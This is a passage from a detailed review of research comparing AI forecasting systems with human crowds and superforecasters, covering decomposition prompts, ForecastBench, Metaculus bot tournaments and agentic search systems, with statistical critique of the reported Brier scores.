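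This matters for the paper's claim that the system beats the crowd under certain conditions, because the researchers found those conditions on the validation set. On that set, when the crowd forecast was between 0.3 and 0.7, the system scored 0.199 and the crowd scored 0.246. The system's lead nearly disappeared on the test set.

| Test forecasts included | Share of forecasts | System | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
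| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd between 0.3 and 0.7 | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| At least five relevant articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| Both of these, and an early forecast date | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 |

In the last row, the system beats the crowd by 0.007, with standard errors of 0.005 and 0.004. The crowd did barely better on these questions than a constant forecast of 50%, and a system can recognise most of the questions only by looking at the crowd forecast first.

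Mixing the system with the crowd is a more convincing use for it. An average that gave the crowd four times the system's weight scored 0.146, better than the crowd's 0.149. A worse forecaster can improve a better one in this way if their errors differ. For these weights,

score of the mix = 0.8 × 0.149 + 0.2 × 0.179 − 0.16 × D

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. A result of 0.146 requires D to be about 0.056, so the system and the crowd typically disagreed by more than 20 percentage points. Without search GPT-4 added nothing to the crowd, which suggests that the useful disagreement came from the news articles.

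All these scores come from a retrospective test. The researchers took precautions against leakage, such as discarding linked pages with no publication date. But *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that date filters fail when articles' dates are unreliable, so the true gap may have been wider than 0.03.

### Twelve models against a human crowd

GPT-4 alone had performed poorly against a human crowd in 2023, so Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, tested a crowd of models. They gave twelve models from companies in six countries 31 yes-or-no questions from the Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Each model forecast each question three times within two days of its opening, and the researchers took the median of all the answers. Nine of the twelve models had no internet access.

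The model crowd scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.85). The paper's subtitle states that the models "rival human crowd accuracy". A small test can miss a real difference, so the result does not show that the two crowds were equally accurate, though many readers took the subtitle to mean that they were.

The scores of individual questions varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.12 for the models and 0.19 for the humans. Treating the two sets of scores as independent, as the study's own test did, the standard error of the difference is

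√(0.12²/31 + 0.19²/31) ≈ 0.04

The 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore extends about 0.08 on either side of the estimate. The models could have been worse than the humans by 0.09 or better by 0.07. The 0.03 gap that Halawi and colleagues found is well within that range, and so is the gap that Alur and colleagues reported between superforecasters and the general public. At this level of noise, a study would need over 400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.03. With 31 questions, even the human crowd's score of 0.19 is not significantly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%.

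Schoenegger and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. The test found equivalence with a margin of 0.081, which they call wide. FutureSearch points out that the human crowd beat a constant 50% by only 0.06, so a large enough study with this margin would find those two equivalent as well. It would also find superforecasters equivalent to the ordinary participants on their platform, though FutureSearch cites scores of 0.146 and 0.195 for the two groups.

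The human crowd was a weaker benchmark than its reported size suggests. Although 925 people made at least one forecast during the tournament, each comparison used the median from the first days of a question. In the tournament GPT-4 entered a few months earlier, the human crowd had scored 0.07, while GPT-4 alone had scored 0.20, the same as the model crowd in the later tournament. The questions were different, so the scores from the two tournaments are not strictly comparable, but the models seem to have drawn level because the humans did worse.

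The model crowd also did not outperform its best member. GPT-4 alone scored better, at 0.15, though the difference was not significant. Many of the other models shared a bias toward Yes, which taking the median cannot remove. The average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the questions resolved Yes.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) suggests that combining forecasts from many models is not enough to make them accurate. Douven asked 15 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about 94 questions that resolved after all their training data ended. Without search, the median of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.343 and the mean 0.313, both clearly worse than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 50%. Douven gave the models only a statement and a date, while Schoenegger and colleagues had also supplied background and resolution criteria, so the two studies are not directly comparable.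 A formula that learned how to weight each model from 160 older questions scored 0.241, which is still close to guessing. On a larger set of questions, Douven compared each model with the market price from the date its training data ended, so that the market had no later news. The models' Brier scores were still about twice the market's on average.

In September 2024, Phan and colleagues made a stronger claim in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, that GPT-4o with two prompts and simple search could beat the Metaculus crowd. According to FutureSearch, the result did not hold up on another set of questions, some of the data were contaminated, and the system beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. FutureSearch estimated that AI systems could already beat the average human forecaster but were very unlikely to be close to the crowd. *Evaluating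 LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) likewise describes the models of 2024 as struggling to come close to a human crowd, and humans were still ahead in live contests such as ForecastBench.

Decomposition of the forecast itself appears in this early work only as a line in a prompt. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 a list of ten "commandments" for superforecasters, one of which was to break seemingly intractable problems into tractable subproblems. GPT-4 scored 0.17 with this prompt, worse than the 0.15 it scored with the shorter prompt of the main experiment. The comparison is weak evidence about the commandment, because the forecasts were made at different times and the new prompt asked for a range instead of a single number. The experiment was designed to test the effect of showing the models the median human forecast.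 After seeing it, GPT-4 improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2 from 0.22 to 0.15, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better than letting the models revise their own.

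## Prompts that tell a model to break the question down

The easiest way to add decomposition to a forecasting system is to ask for it in the prompt. The model then splits the question, assesses the parts and combines its assessments, without separate research on each part. Two studies compared such prompts with simpler ones on the same questions. Neither found a reliable gain, but both comparisons have flaws that make the result less clear.

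### Seven strategies on Google's internal market

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, turned advice for human forecasters into prompts for PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022. Their questions came from GleanGen, a prediction market where more than 2,000 Google employees traded a play currency. They dropped questions about Google's affairs, which left 351 events for the main experiments and 341 for a later check. To give the model and the market similar information, they made all the forecasts as of 1 August 2022, when 78 of the main events were open.

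The basic prompt described the event and requested a probability. The forecaster prompt added the superforecaster instructions that Schoenegger and Park had given GPT-4. The other strategies used several model calls in sequence. For "base rates", PaLM 2 generated a question about how often similar events happen, answered it from memory and then forecast. For "both sides", it wrote a case for and a case against. For the simulated crowd, it chose experts suited to the question and forecast in their roles. For the news strategy, it read headlines from the *New York Times* and the technology forum Hacker News.

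The breakdown strategy had the model list sequences of events that would lead to a yes, then sequences that would lead to a no, and read both lists before forecasting. The example in the prompt was whether Kamala Harris would be the Democratic nominee in 2024. In one sequence leading to a yes, Joe Biden decides not to run and the party selects Harris. In another, he dies in office, Harris becomes president and the party selects her. The prompts include no instruction to estimate the probability of any step, so this is the loosest form of decomposition.

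| Forecaster | Brier score | Events that happened | Events that did not | Weighted score | Brier score, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human market | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.175 | 0.141 |
| Basic prompt | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 | 0.106 |
| News | 0.124 | 0.335 | 0.055 | 0.195 | 0.114 |
| Forecaster prompt | 0.148 | 0.333 | 0.086 | 0.210 | 0.121 |
| Both sides | 0.155 | 0.341 | 0.091 | 0.216 | 0.144 |
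| Base rates | 0.156 | 0.455 | 0.053 | 0.254 | 0.123 |
| Simulated crowd | 0.171 | 0.218 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.161 |
| Breakdown | 0.190 | 0.238 | 0.173 | 0.205 | 0.182 |

On the ordinary Brier score, the basic prompt beat the market and all the other strategies, and the breakdown strategy came last on both sets of events. Judging from the scores, about 20 of the 78 events happened. Someone who knew that and forecast 26% for every event would have scored 0.191, almost the same as breakdown.

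Pratt and colleagues doubted that the basic prompt was as good as it seemed. They suspected that PaLM 2 gave low probabilities to almost anything, which improves the score when most events do not happen. To check, they reworded each event as its opposite, changing "Candidate A becomes president" to "Candidate A does not become president", for example. PaLM 2 gave the original events an average probability of 25% and their opposites 60%, which add up to 86% instead of 100%. Forecasts derived from the reversed wording scored 0.181, compared with 0.122 for the original wording, with the same model and events.

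They also calculated a weighted score, which is the simple average of the Brier score on events that happened and the Brier score on events that did not. On this score, the market comes first, and breakdown moves from last to fourth of the seven model strategies, still slightly behind the basic prompt.

The weighted score has a bias of its own, because honest forecasts no longer earn the best expected score. If a share b of the events happens and a forecaster believes that one event has a chance q, the best probability to report is

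q(1 − b) / [q(1 − b) + b(1 − q)]

With b at 0.25, a forecaster who believes an event has a 25% chance should report 50%, and one who believes it has a 10% chance should report 25%. Raising all the forecasts therefore tends to improve the score, and the breakdown prompt seems to have done that. It scored better than the market on events that happened, and more than three times worse than the basic prompt on events that did not.

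Breaking the question down may not have caused the rise. In a separate test, PaLM 2 gave consistently higher probabilities when it had to write a rationale before its forecast. Only the breakdown and simulated-crowd strategies had a final prompt that told the model to talk through its rationale first, and those two did best on events that happened and worst on events that did not. A comparison with a prompt that requested a rationale but no breakdown would have separated the two effects.

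### Thirty-seven instructions and four models

In a much broader test, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared a one-sentence control prompt requesting a probability with 37 variants, each adding or changing one instruction. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) answered 100 ForecastBench questions under every prompt, without search. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

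Three of the prompt variants tell the model to break the question down, either explicitly or in effect. A fourth, Bayesian reasoning, resembles the method of starting from a base rate and updating it one factor at a time. The table compares these variants with the most relevant other prompts. A negative difference means a better score than the control.

| Prompt | Instruction | Difference in Brier score | Significant after correction? |
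|---|---|---|---|
| Time decomposition | Estimate a probability for each period before the deadline, then combine | −0.013 | No |
| Event decomposition | Estimate a probability for each key event or factor, then combine | +0.002 | No |
| Fermi estimate | Estimate the main components, then combine | +0.004 | No |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior and update it for each piece of information | +0.025 | Yes, worse |
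| Chain of thought | Reason step by step | −0.016 | No |
| Frequency | Say how many of 100 similar cases would happen | −0.019 | Yes, better |
| Base rate first | Start from the historical frequency and adjust | −0.016 | Yes, better |
| Step-back | State a general principle first | −0.015 | Yes, better |
| Propose, evaluate, select | Write five candidate answers and choose one | +0.028 | Yes, worse |

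The correction is needed because about two of 37 useless prompts would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. Schoenegger and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass.

These figures come from their secondary analysis. In the primary analysis, which used a statistical model that allows for differences between questions and between language models, the two harmful prompts remained significant and no prompt helped. But the published numbers suggest a mistake in the primary analysis. The 37 estimates add up to almost exactly zero, and each is about 0.005 higher than the plain difference from the control. This would happen if the software had compared each prompt with the average of all 37 instead of with the control. The p-values also seem to have been corrected twice. The frequency prompt's z-ratio of −2.56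 normally corresponds to a p-value of 0.01, but the table lists an uncorrected value of 0.128 and a corrected value of 0.774.

The secondary analysis has a weakness too, because it treats four models' answers to one question as four independent results. This makes the findings look more certain than they are. Even under that assumption, the 95% confidence interval for event decomposition runs from about −0.011 to +0.015, so a small gain or a small loss remains possible.

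Chain of thought is the more informative comparison because it also makes the model write out its reasoning. Event decomposition scored 0.018 worse than chain of thought, the Fermi estimate 0.020 worse and time decomposition 0.003 worse. The paper does not test these differences for significance, but they are no evidence that splitting a question adds anything to ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

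Some of the apparent gains may have the same cause as PaLM 2's good score. The frequency and base-rate prompts had the lowest average forecasts, at about 43%, while the four prompts with the worst scores all averaged 47% or more. If fewer than 43% of the questions resolved Yes, a prompt could improve the score just by lowering every forecast.

Other evidence on base rates is also mixed. Prompting PaLM 2 to use them made its forecasts worse, especially for events that happened. But Metaculus (2026) reports that in a survey of bot makers after a live tournament in fall 2025, 40% of the top 15 prize-winners said they calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the bottom half. A bot with a search tool can look up a base rate, while PaLM 2 had to recall it.

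In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two models trained to reason before answering, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. The prompts included combinations of the better instructions, prompts generated by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools, and prompts from earlier forecasting papers. None improved the forecasts significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The prompt with the ten superforecasting commandments made almost no difference.

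The worst of the 18 prompts was another decomposition prompt, which superforecasters had written for ForecastBench. The model lists two or three statements that would change the odds of the event, gives new odds assuming each is true, and then makes a final forecast. This prompt scored 0.016 worse than the control, a difference that was significant in the flawed primary analysis but not in the secondary one after correction.

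The prompt's instructions omit two quantities that the law of total probability requires, which may explain the poor result. They don't call for the probability of each scenario or the probability of the outcome if that scenario does not occur. In the example of the minister facing an inquiry, a model following the prompt would estimate only the 60% chance that she resigns if the inquiry goes against her, and a model that relies on this number will forecast above the correct answer of 25%. Forecasts under this prompt averaged 50%, while the six models' averages over all the prompts were between 41% and 45%.

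### Letting a program write the prompts

People may be bad at writing prompts for language models. Metaculus' *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting*, from June 2025, describes an attempt to have software write them instead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 prompts, and a test model used each one to forecast 112 questions with the help of recent news. Gemini then altered and combined the five best prompts to make the next 25. After 100 prompts had been written, the best ones were tested on 230 other questions.

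The questions were still open, so the program scored each forecast against the Metaculus crowd. For a forecast p and a crowd forecast c, the score was

100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

A forecast of 50% scores zero, and copying the crowd's forecast gets the maximum score, which was 38.8 on the test questions. Scoring against the crowd avoids waiting months for the questions to resolve, but it penalises a model for being right when the crowd is wrong.

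| Model | Standard prompt | Best prompt in training | Second-best in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

The 90% margins of error range from about 4 to 8 points, so only the improvement to 11.7 for GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model, is clearly more than noise. The successful prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on "red/blue teaming", in which the model argues opposing sides, rather than centring on decomposition. Many other prompts made the forecasts worse, and they also scored poorly on the test questions. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their names tended to do badly, as in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues.

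The improvement for GPT-4.1 did not carry over to its first live contest, the fall 2025 tournament of about 350 questions. It averaged 2.76 points per question with the optimised prompt and 4.71 without it, according to Metaculus's second analysis of prompt optimisation, published in May 2026. Metaculus suggests several possible reasons: some crowd forecasts may have been out of date, the training questions may have been unrepresentative, and the program had judged prompts on single forecasts while the live bot combined several.

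The optimised prompt did better in the next tournament, in spring 2026. GPT-4.1 with this prompt came seventh among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself, with 6.84 points per question, just ahead of some newer models with the standard prompt. GPT-4.1 with the standard prompt is not in the published top twelve, so if it took part, it scored less than the twelfth bot's 5.89. The confidence intervals extend several points in each direction, and the two tournaments together do not show whether the prompt helps.

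### Why the instruction may add so little

A model that reasons in steps may already decompose the question without being told to. If asked whether a bill will pass, it can consider the committee, the lower house and the upper house. Reasoning-trained models such as o1 do this kind of work in hidden text before they answer, which changes what a basic prompt measures. Older models often responded to such a prompt with a single unexplained number, whereas a reasoning model's forecast may contain an unrecorded decomposition even when it is counted as holistic.

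That explanation does not fit all the results, because it implies that new prompts should help older models and leave reasoning models unchanged. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gained nothing from its optimised prompts, but the prompts written for GPT-4.1 helped o4-mini, another reasoning model, and did not help Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning mode switched off. Metaculus tentatively concluded that prompts carry over better between models from the same company. Schoenegger and colleagues found largely the same prompt effects after adding o1 and o1-mini, which were no more accurate than GPT-4o on the study's questions.

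The fact that an instruction adds no new information cannot be the full explanation either, because the students tested by Armstrong and colleagues gained from decomposition without any new information. A model could benefit in the same way, as long as its errors on the parts are not all in the same direction.

When a model breaks a question down within a single prompt, the errors in its estimates are often related. One question in the 2024 set was whether four SpaceX Starship launches would reach space that year. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, after a single test flight. If it split the question into the number of launches and the share that would succeed, the same missing news would distort both estimates. The model also writes each estimate after reading its previous ones, so an early mistake can spread to the rest. Separate research on each sub-question could supply the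 missing news, but none of the experiments described here did that.

Many of the questions also had little to break down, such as whether the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport would be higher on 15 December than a week earlier. A method that helps with multi-stage political questions could show no effect when results are averaged over questions like that. Neither study separately reports results for questions with a natural chain of steps.

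No one ran the event, time or Fermi prompts on a reasoning model, and all the models in the two studies date from 2024 or earlier. The samples were also small. Judging by the spread of the results for event decomposition, detecting a difference of 0.01 in Brier score with 80% probability would take about 1,300 independent forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues had 391 forecasts on only 100 questions.

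## Live contests in which humans stayed ahead, 2024 to 2025

Most early comparisons with human crowds were either too small to detect a realistic gap or open to leakage. Two live benchmarks that began in 2024 ruled out leakage. ForecastBench generates its questions automatically, while Metaculus writes its own and pays Pro forecasters to answer some of them. By the end of 2025, AI systems had overtaken the general public on these benchmarks and come close to strong crowds, but still lost to selected experts.

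### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that updates a bank of possible questions every night. At the time, the bank held 6,435 questions from nine sources. About a third were market questions, which the program copies from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The rest were dataset questions, which it makes by filling in templates with data from public databases. For example, a question based on ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest, might be whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Other dataset questions concern share prices, economic statistics and facts tracked on Wikipedia.

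Every two weeks the program draws 1,000 questions, and AI teams get 24 hours to answer them, too little time to do it by hand. Each dataset question requires forecasts for eight dates, from one week to ten years ahead.

This process makes it easy to produce many questions, but they are not always useful. Alur and colleagues object that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings and that the Metaculus tournaments have included questions on podcast rankings.

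Market questions can stay open for years, so until one resolves, *ForecastBench* scores each forecast against the platform's latest crowd forecast. A good score on these questions therefore partly reflects agreement with other forecasters. The usual reference points also do not apply. In the 2024 version of the *ForecastBench* paper (Karger, Chen and colleagues), a constant forecast of 50% scored 0.184 on the market questions, instead of the 0.25 it would score if they had all resolved.

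### The first result

For the human comparison, Karger and colleagues took 200 of the 1,000 questions. They recruited 500 members of the public, who each spent an hour on 20 questions, and 39 superforecasters, who each had nine days for 20 questions. About halfway through, the superforecasters could see and discuss one another's forecasts and answer more questions. The benchmark uses each group's median forecast.

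The researchers tested 17 models with up to seven setups. The simplest was a bare request for a probability. Others added a reasoning prompt and news articles, both from the system built by Halawi and colleagues. Some also supplied a "freeze value", which was the crowd forecast for a market question or the current value of the statistic for a dataset question. The last setup combined three models and three prompts written by superforecasters, but it did not reach the top ten.

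These are Brier scores from the 2025 version of the paper:

| Forecaster | Information supplied | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | – | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | – | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Freeze values | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Freeze values and news | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.127 |
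| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Neither | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters beat the best model by 0.026 (p < 0.001). The 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, but the test compared the forecasters on the same questions, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty. Claude came closer to the truth than the superforecasters on 31% of the questions.

Claude and the public performed almost equally overall. Claude did better than the public on dataset questions but worse on market questions, even though its prompt included the crowd forecast for those.

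The 2024 version reported 0.092 for the superforecasters and 0.114 for both the public and Claude. It covered forecasts up to 90 days ahead, and the 2025 version covered up to 180 days. Scores on market questions worsened for everyone between the two versions, probably because more of the questions had resolved, and an actual outcome of 0 or 1 is usually further from a forecast than another crowd's forecast is. The superforecasters' lead over the best model hardly changed.

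On the full set of 1,000 questions, adding news articles to the freeze values worsened Claude's score from 0.123 to 0.143 and GPT-4o's from 0.128 to 0.137, although news had produced most of the improvement in the system built by Halawi and colleagues. The freeze values may have made the articles redundant, since a crowd forecast already reflects most of the news.

### Questions with two parts

Half of the 1,000 questions are combination questions, which are directly relevant to decomposition. Each pairs two ordinary questions and requires probabilities for four outcomes: both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Suppose a stock index has a 0.4 chance of reaching a record high and the economy has a 0.2 chance of entering a recession. If the events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.08, but a recession makes a record high less likely, so the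 correct probability is lower.

The human forecasters weren't given the combination questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their forecasts for the two parts as if the events were independent, which probably understates how well people would have done. With combination questions included, the 2025 version gives scores of 0.076 for the superforecasters, 0.096 for the public and 0.130 for the best model, GPT-4o. Including them doubled the superforecasters' lead over the best model to 0.054.

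Scores should be lower on combination questions, because only one of the four outcomes can happen. Someone who gives each outcome 25% scores 0.19. The human scores fell when these questions were added, but the best model's score rose slightly.

Superforecasters may have won partly because they forecast the parts better. That does not explain the public's lead, because the public matched the best model on ordinary questions and was ahead by 0.034 only once the combination questions were included. The models of 2024 seem to have been bad at combining probabilities, and might have done better by multiplying their forecasts for the parts than by answering directly. Researchers can test this with the benchmark's data, which include each model's forecasts for the parts, by multiplying those forecasts and comparing the result with the model's answer for the combination.

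### The October 2025 update

The superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, while newer models were answering questions from 2025, so their plain Brier scores were not comparable. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score to deal with this. For dataset questions it uses a statistical model of the form

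score = forecaster's average level + difficulty of the question + chance

The adjustment removes the estimated difficulty, so poor scores on hard questions and good scores on easy ones both count for less. For market questions, the measure of difficulty is the market's Brier score.

For dataset questions, the method links the two years through older models that answered questions in both. Suppose an old model trailed the superforecasters by 0.04 in 2024, and a new model beats the old one by 0.02 in 2025. The method puts the new model 0.02 behind the superforecasters, although the new model and the superforecasters answered no questions in common. This works only if the old model forecasts as well in 2025 as in 2024. It may forecast worse, because its training data are a year older and it receives no news, and that would make the new model look too good. The prompts include the latest value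 of each statistic, which should limit the problem.

On this adjusted scale, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. The public's median forecast fell from second on the leaderboard, behind only the superforecasters, to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line, they projected that the models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

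GPT-4.5's score depended partly on market forecasts. Its prompts for market questions included the market forecast, and its answers correlated with those forecasts at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The update therefore introduced a separate Baseline leaderboard, where models get no market forecasts and no tools. Scores on market questions there were improving by 0.036 a year, more than twice as fast as on the Tournament leaderboard, where models could copy the market forecasts.

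One reader raised a different objection, that the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters. The gap between the best model and a typical individual superforecaster was therefore probably smaller than 0.02.

The models on the leaderboard also had only basic prompts and no access to news, so these results reveal little about scaffolds. Bastani and colleagues expected better prompts, fine-tuning or current information to improve them. Outside teams could now enter complete systems on the Tournament leaderboard, but a new entry is ranked only after 50 days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. A system that joined in the round of 9 November 2025 could not appear before the end of December.

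### Bots against Pros

The Metaculus tournaments test complete systems, because anyone can enter a bot with any scaffold. In the second quarter of 2025, 54 bot makers competed for $30,000 on 348 questions. Metaculus also ran 42 bots of its own with a simple shared scaffold. These bots typically search once for news, run one prompt five times and combine the forecasts. Each question stayed open to bots for two hours.

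Ten Pros answered a random sample of about 100 of the questions. They had two days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so the bots had no human answers to copy.

To choose a bot team, Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer. It then compares the team's median forecast with the Pros' median on the shared questions. For numeric questions, it averages the forecast distributions. Using separate questions prevents Metaculus from picking bots because they were lucky on the comparison questions. In 2024 Metaculus used whichever team size had scored best, which was nine bots in the third quarter and one in the fourth. Since early 2025 it has taken the top ten.

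The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

One question in late 2024 was whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The bot gave this a 3% chance and the Pros 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, an outcome to which the bot had given 97% and the Pros 28%, so the bot's score was 100 × ln(0.97 ÷ 0.28) = +124. But the bot was lucky. In its comments, it put Nvidia's market value at $1.2 trillion, when the true figure was about $3.6 trillion. If Nvidia had finished first, the score would have been 100 × ln(0.03 ÷ 0.72) = −318.

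| Quarter | Shared questions | Average score | 95% interval | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 113 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Q2 2025 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | −14.8 |

An average of −20 means the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the Pros gave it, since e^(−0.20) is 0.82. The Pros won every quarter, and the result was statistically significant in all but the fourth quarter of 2024. In both quarters of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every individual bot.

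### Why the series shows no trend

The differences between quarters could easily be chance, even though the scores seem to show the bots falling further behind. Metaculus points out that a constant true score of −15 would be consistent with the results, and −15 lies inside all four intervals. Even the largest change, from −8.9 to −20.0, is not significant at the 5% level (p is about 0.09 if the two quarters are independent). With fewer than 100 questions, a single one can change the average a lot. The opposite outcome on the Nvidia question would have lowered that quarter's average by more than four points, which is more than the change from the quarter before.

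The first two tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. In early 2025 Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, and the bots did very badly on multiple choice, scoring −37.5 in the first quarter and −32.9 in the second. On yes-or-no questions alone, the first-quarter result was similar to the 2024 results.

The score also depends on the Pros, who may have improved. Metaculus suggests that they had learned to work as a team and that AI tools had sped up their research. Bots could have improved without closing the gap. Metaculus's GPT-4o bot came 4th of 55 in the first tournament, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, which suggests that the other bots were improving. This is weak evidence, because Metaculus changed the bot's prompt and news source along the way, and the rankings of a similar bot built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much more erratic.

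The next comparison with Pros took place in spring 2026, when Metaculus measured a gap of only 1.25 points.

### What the Pros did better

The most detailed comparison of the two teams comes from the first tournament, where Metaculus found that the bot team was worse than the Pros at both calibration and discrimination. The bot team's forecasts tended to be too high. When they were around 29%, the events happened only 12% of the time. As for discrimination, the Pros' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with 21 points for the bot team.

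The bots' forecasts on related questions were also inconsistent. Metaculus asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion on a certain date, whether it would exceed $2 trillion, and whether it would fall between the two. The first probability should equal the sum of the other two. Over sets of questions like this, the Pros' sums were on average 1.02 times their direct forecasts, and the bot team's were 1.24 times. Most individual bots were considerably worse.

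This is a problem for any scaffold that adds up the probabilities of separate scenarios. If one of these bots had forecast the first crypto question that way, its answer would have been about a quarter higher than its direct forecast, and the bots' forecasts were already too high on average. Phil Godzin, whose bot made up the whole team in the fourth quarter of 2024, had a language model group related questions and forecast them together to make the answers consistent. He thought this step explained much of his success.

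### Bots in open competitions

Metaculus also runs a regular Cup for ordinary users, many of them skilled amateurs, and their crowd forecast is harder to beat than that of the surveyed public. In early 2025 Wilson and Bash of Metaculus compared a bot team with the crowd on 27 Cup questions, and the crowd won by 4.8 points. Pros beat the bots by 17.7 points in the same quarter, which suggests the bots were closer to the crowd than to the Pros. But the two comparisons used different questions, and 27 questions are too few for a firm conclusion.

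Wilson and Bash also entered two Metaculus bots directly in the Cup. The bot built on OpenAI's o1 model came 25th of 617, while the GPT-4o bot finished near the bottom. One of the 42 questions was how high the better of the two bots would rank. The o1 bot did much better than the crowd on this question, which lifted it from 34th place to 25th.

The startup Mantic's system did better still, coming eighth of 549 in the Summer 2025 Cup, the first time a bot had reached the top ten, according to a TIME report that the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2025) quotes. It finished five places behind the crowd forecast. In the fall 2025 Cup, Mantic came fourth among more than 500 participants.

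Ranks like these can overstate a bot's skill because the Cup adds up points over all questions and many people answer only a few. In the Summer Cup, a Metaculus bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th overall, in the top 7%. It also came 37th among the 51 participants who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom third of that group. In the fall, the same bot came 23rd both overall and among the 42 regular participants, slightly below the middle of the smaller group. Mantic's fourth place was a strong result in either ranking.

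Mantic did well in the Cup but did not match the Pros. Its bot was on the team that lost to them by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and all ten Pros beat it individually. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, which uses questions from two quarters of a Metaculus tournament, also places language models below the experts.

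## Systems that search for themselves and reconcile their own forecasts

Most early systems searched for news once, with queries fixed in advance, and forecast from the results. In 2024 developers began to build systems that base each new search on the results of earlier ones, as a human researcher would. Many follow a pattern called ReAct, in which a model writes out its reasoning, uses a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and repeats.

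*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) describes an early example. One copy of GPT-4o plans the research and delegates it to other copies, which run Google searches or Python simulations. The planner then makes the forecast for the whole question. Delegation was necessary because a single agent used up its text limit on technical instructions for the tools and often timed out.

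On 201 questions from the prediction market Manifold, the median of three runs of Hsieh and colleagues' system scored 0.169, compared with 0.172 for the market price, 0.210 for GPT-4o alone, and 0.177 for the system of Halawi and colleagues, rebuilt with GPT-4o. The lead of 0.003 over the market is well within chance. FutureSearch adds that the market was probably a weak benchmark, since many of the questions would have attracted few traders. The market prices also dated from 15 April 2024, while the system ran at an unspecified later date, with only Google's date filter to exclude news from after the prices were recorded. In the example that Hsieh and colleagues published, the searches found no useful data, so the model made up a base rate and the inputs for its simulation.

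### How the AIA Forecaster works

The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, has been tested in much more detail. For each question, it starts ten agents, normally copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Each agent runs its own agentic search, then writes its reasoning and a probability.

A supervisor, another model with access to search, then reads the ten sets of reasoning and looks for disagreements, such as different base rates or contradictory factual claims. It searches for information to resolve them, gives a new probability and rates its confidence in the change. If its confidence is high, the new probability replaces the mean of the ten forecasts. Otherwise the system keeps the mean. Platt scaling then pushes the result away from 0.5.

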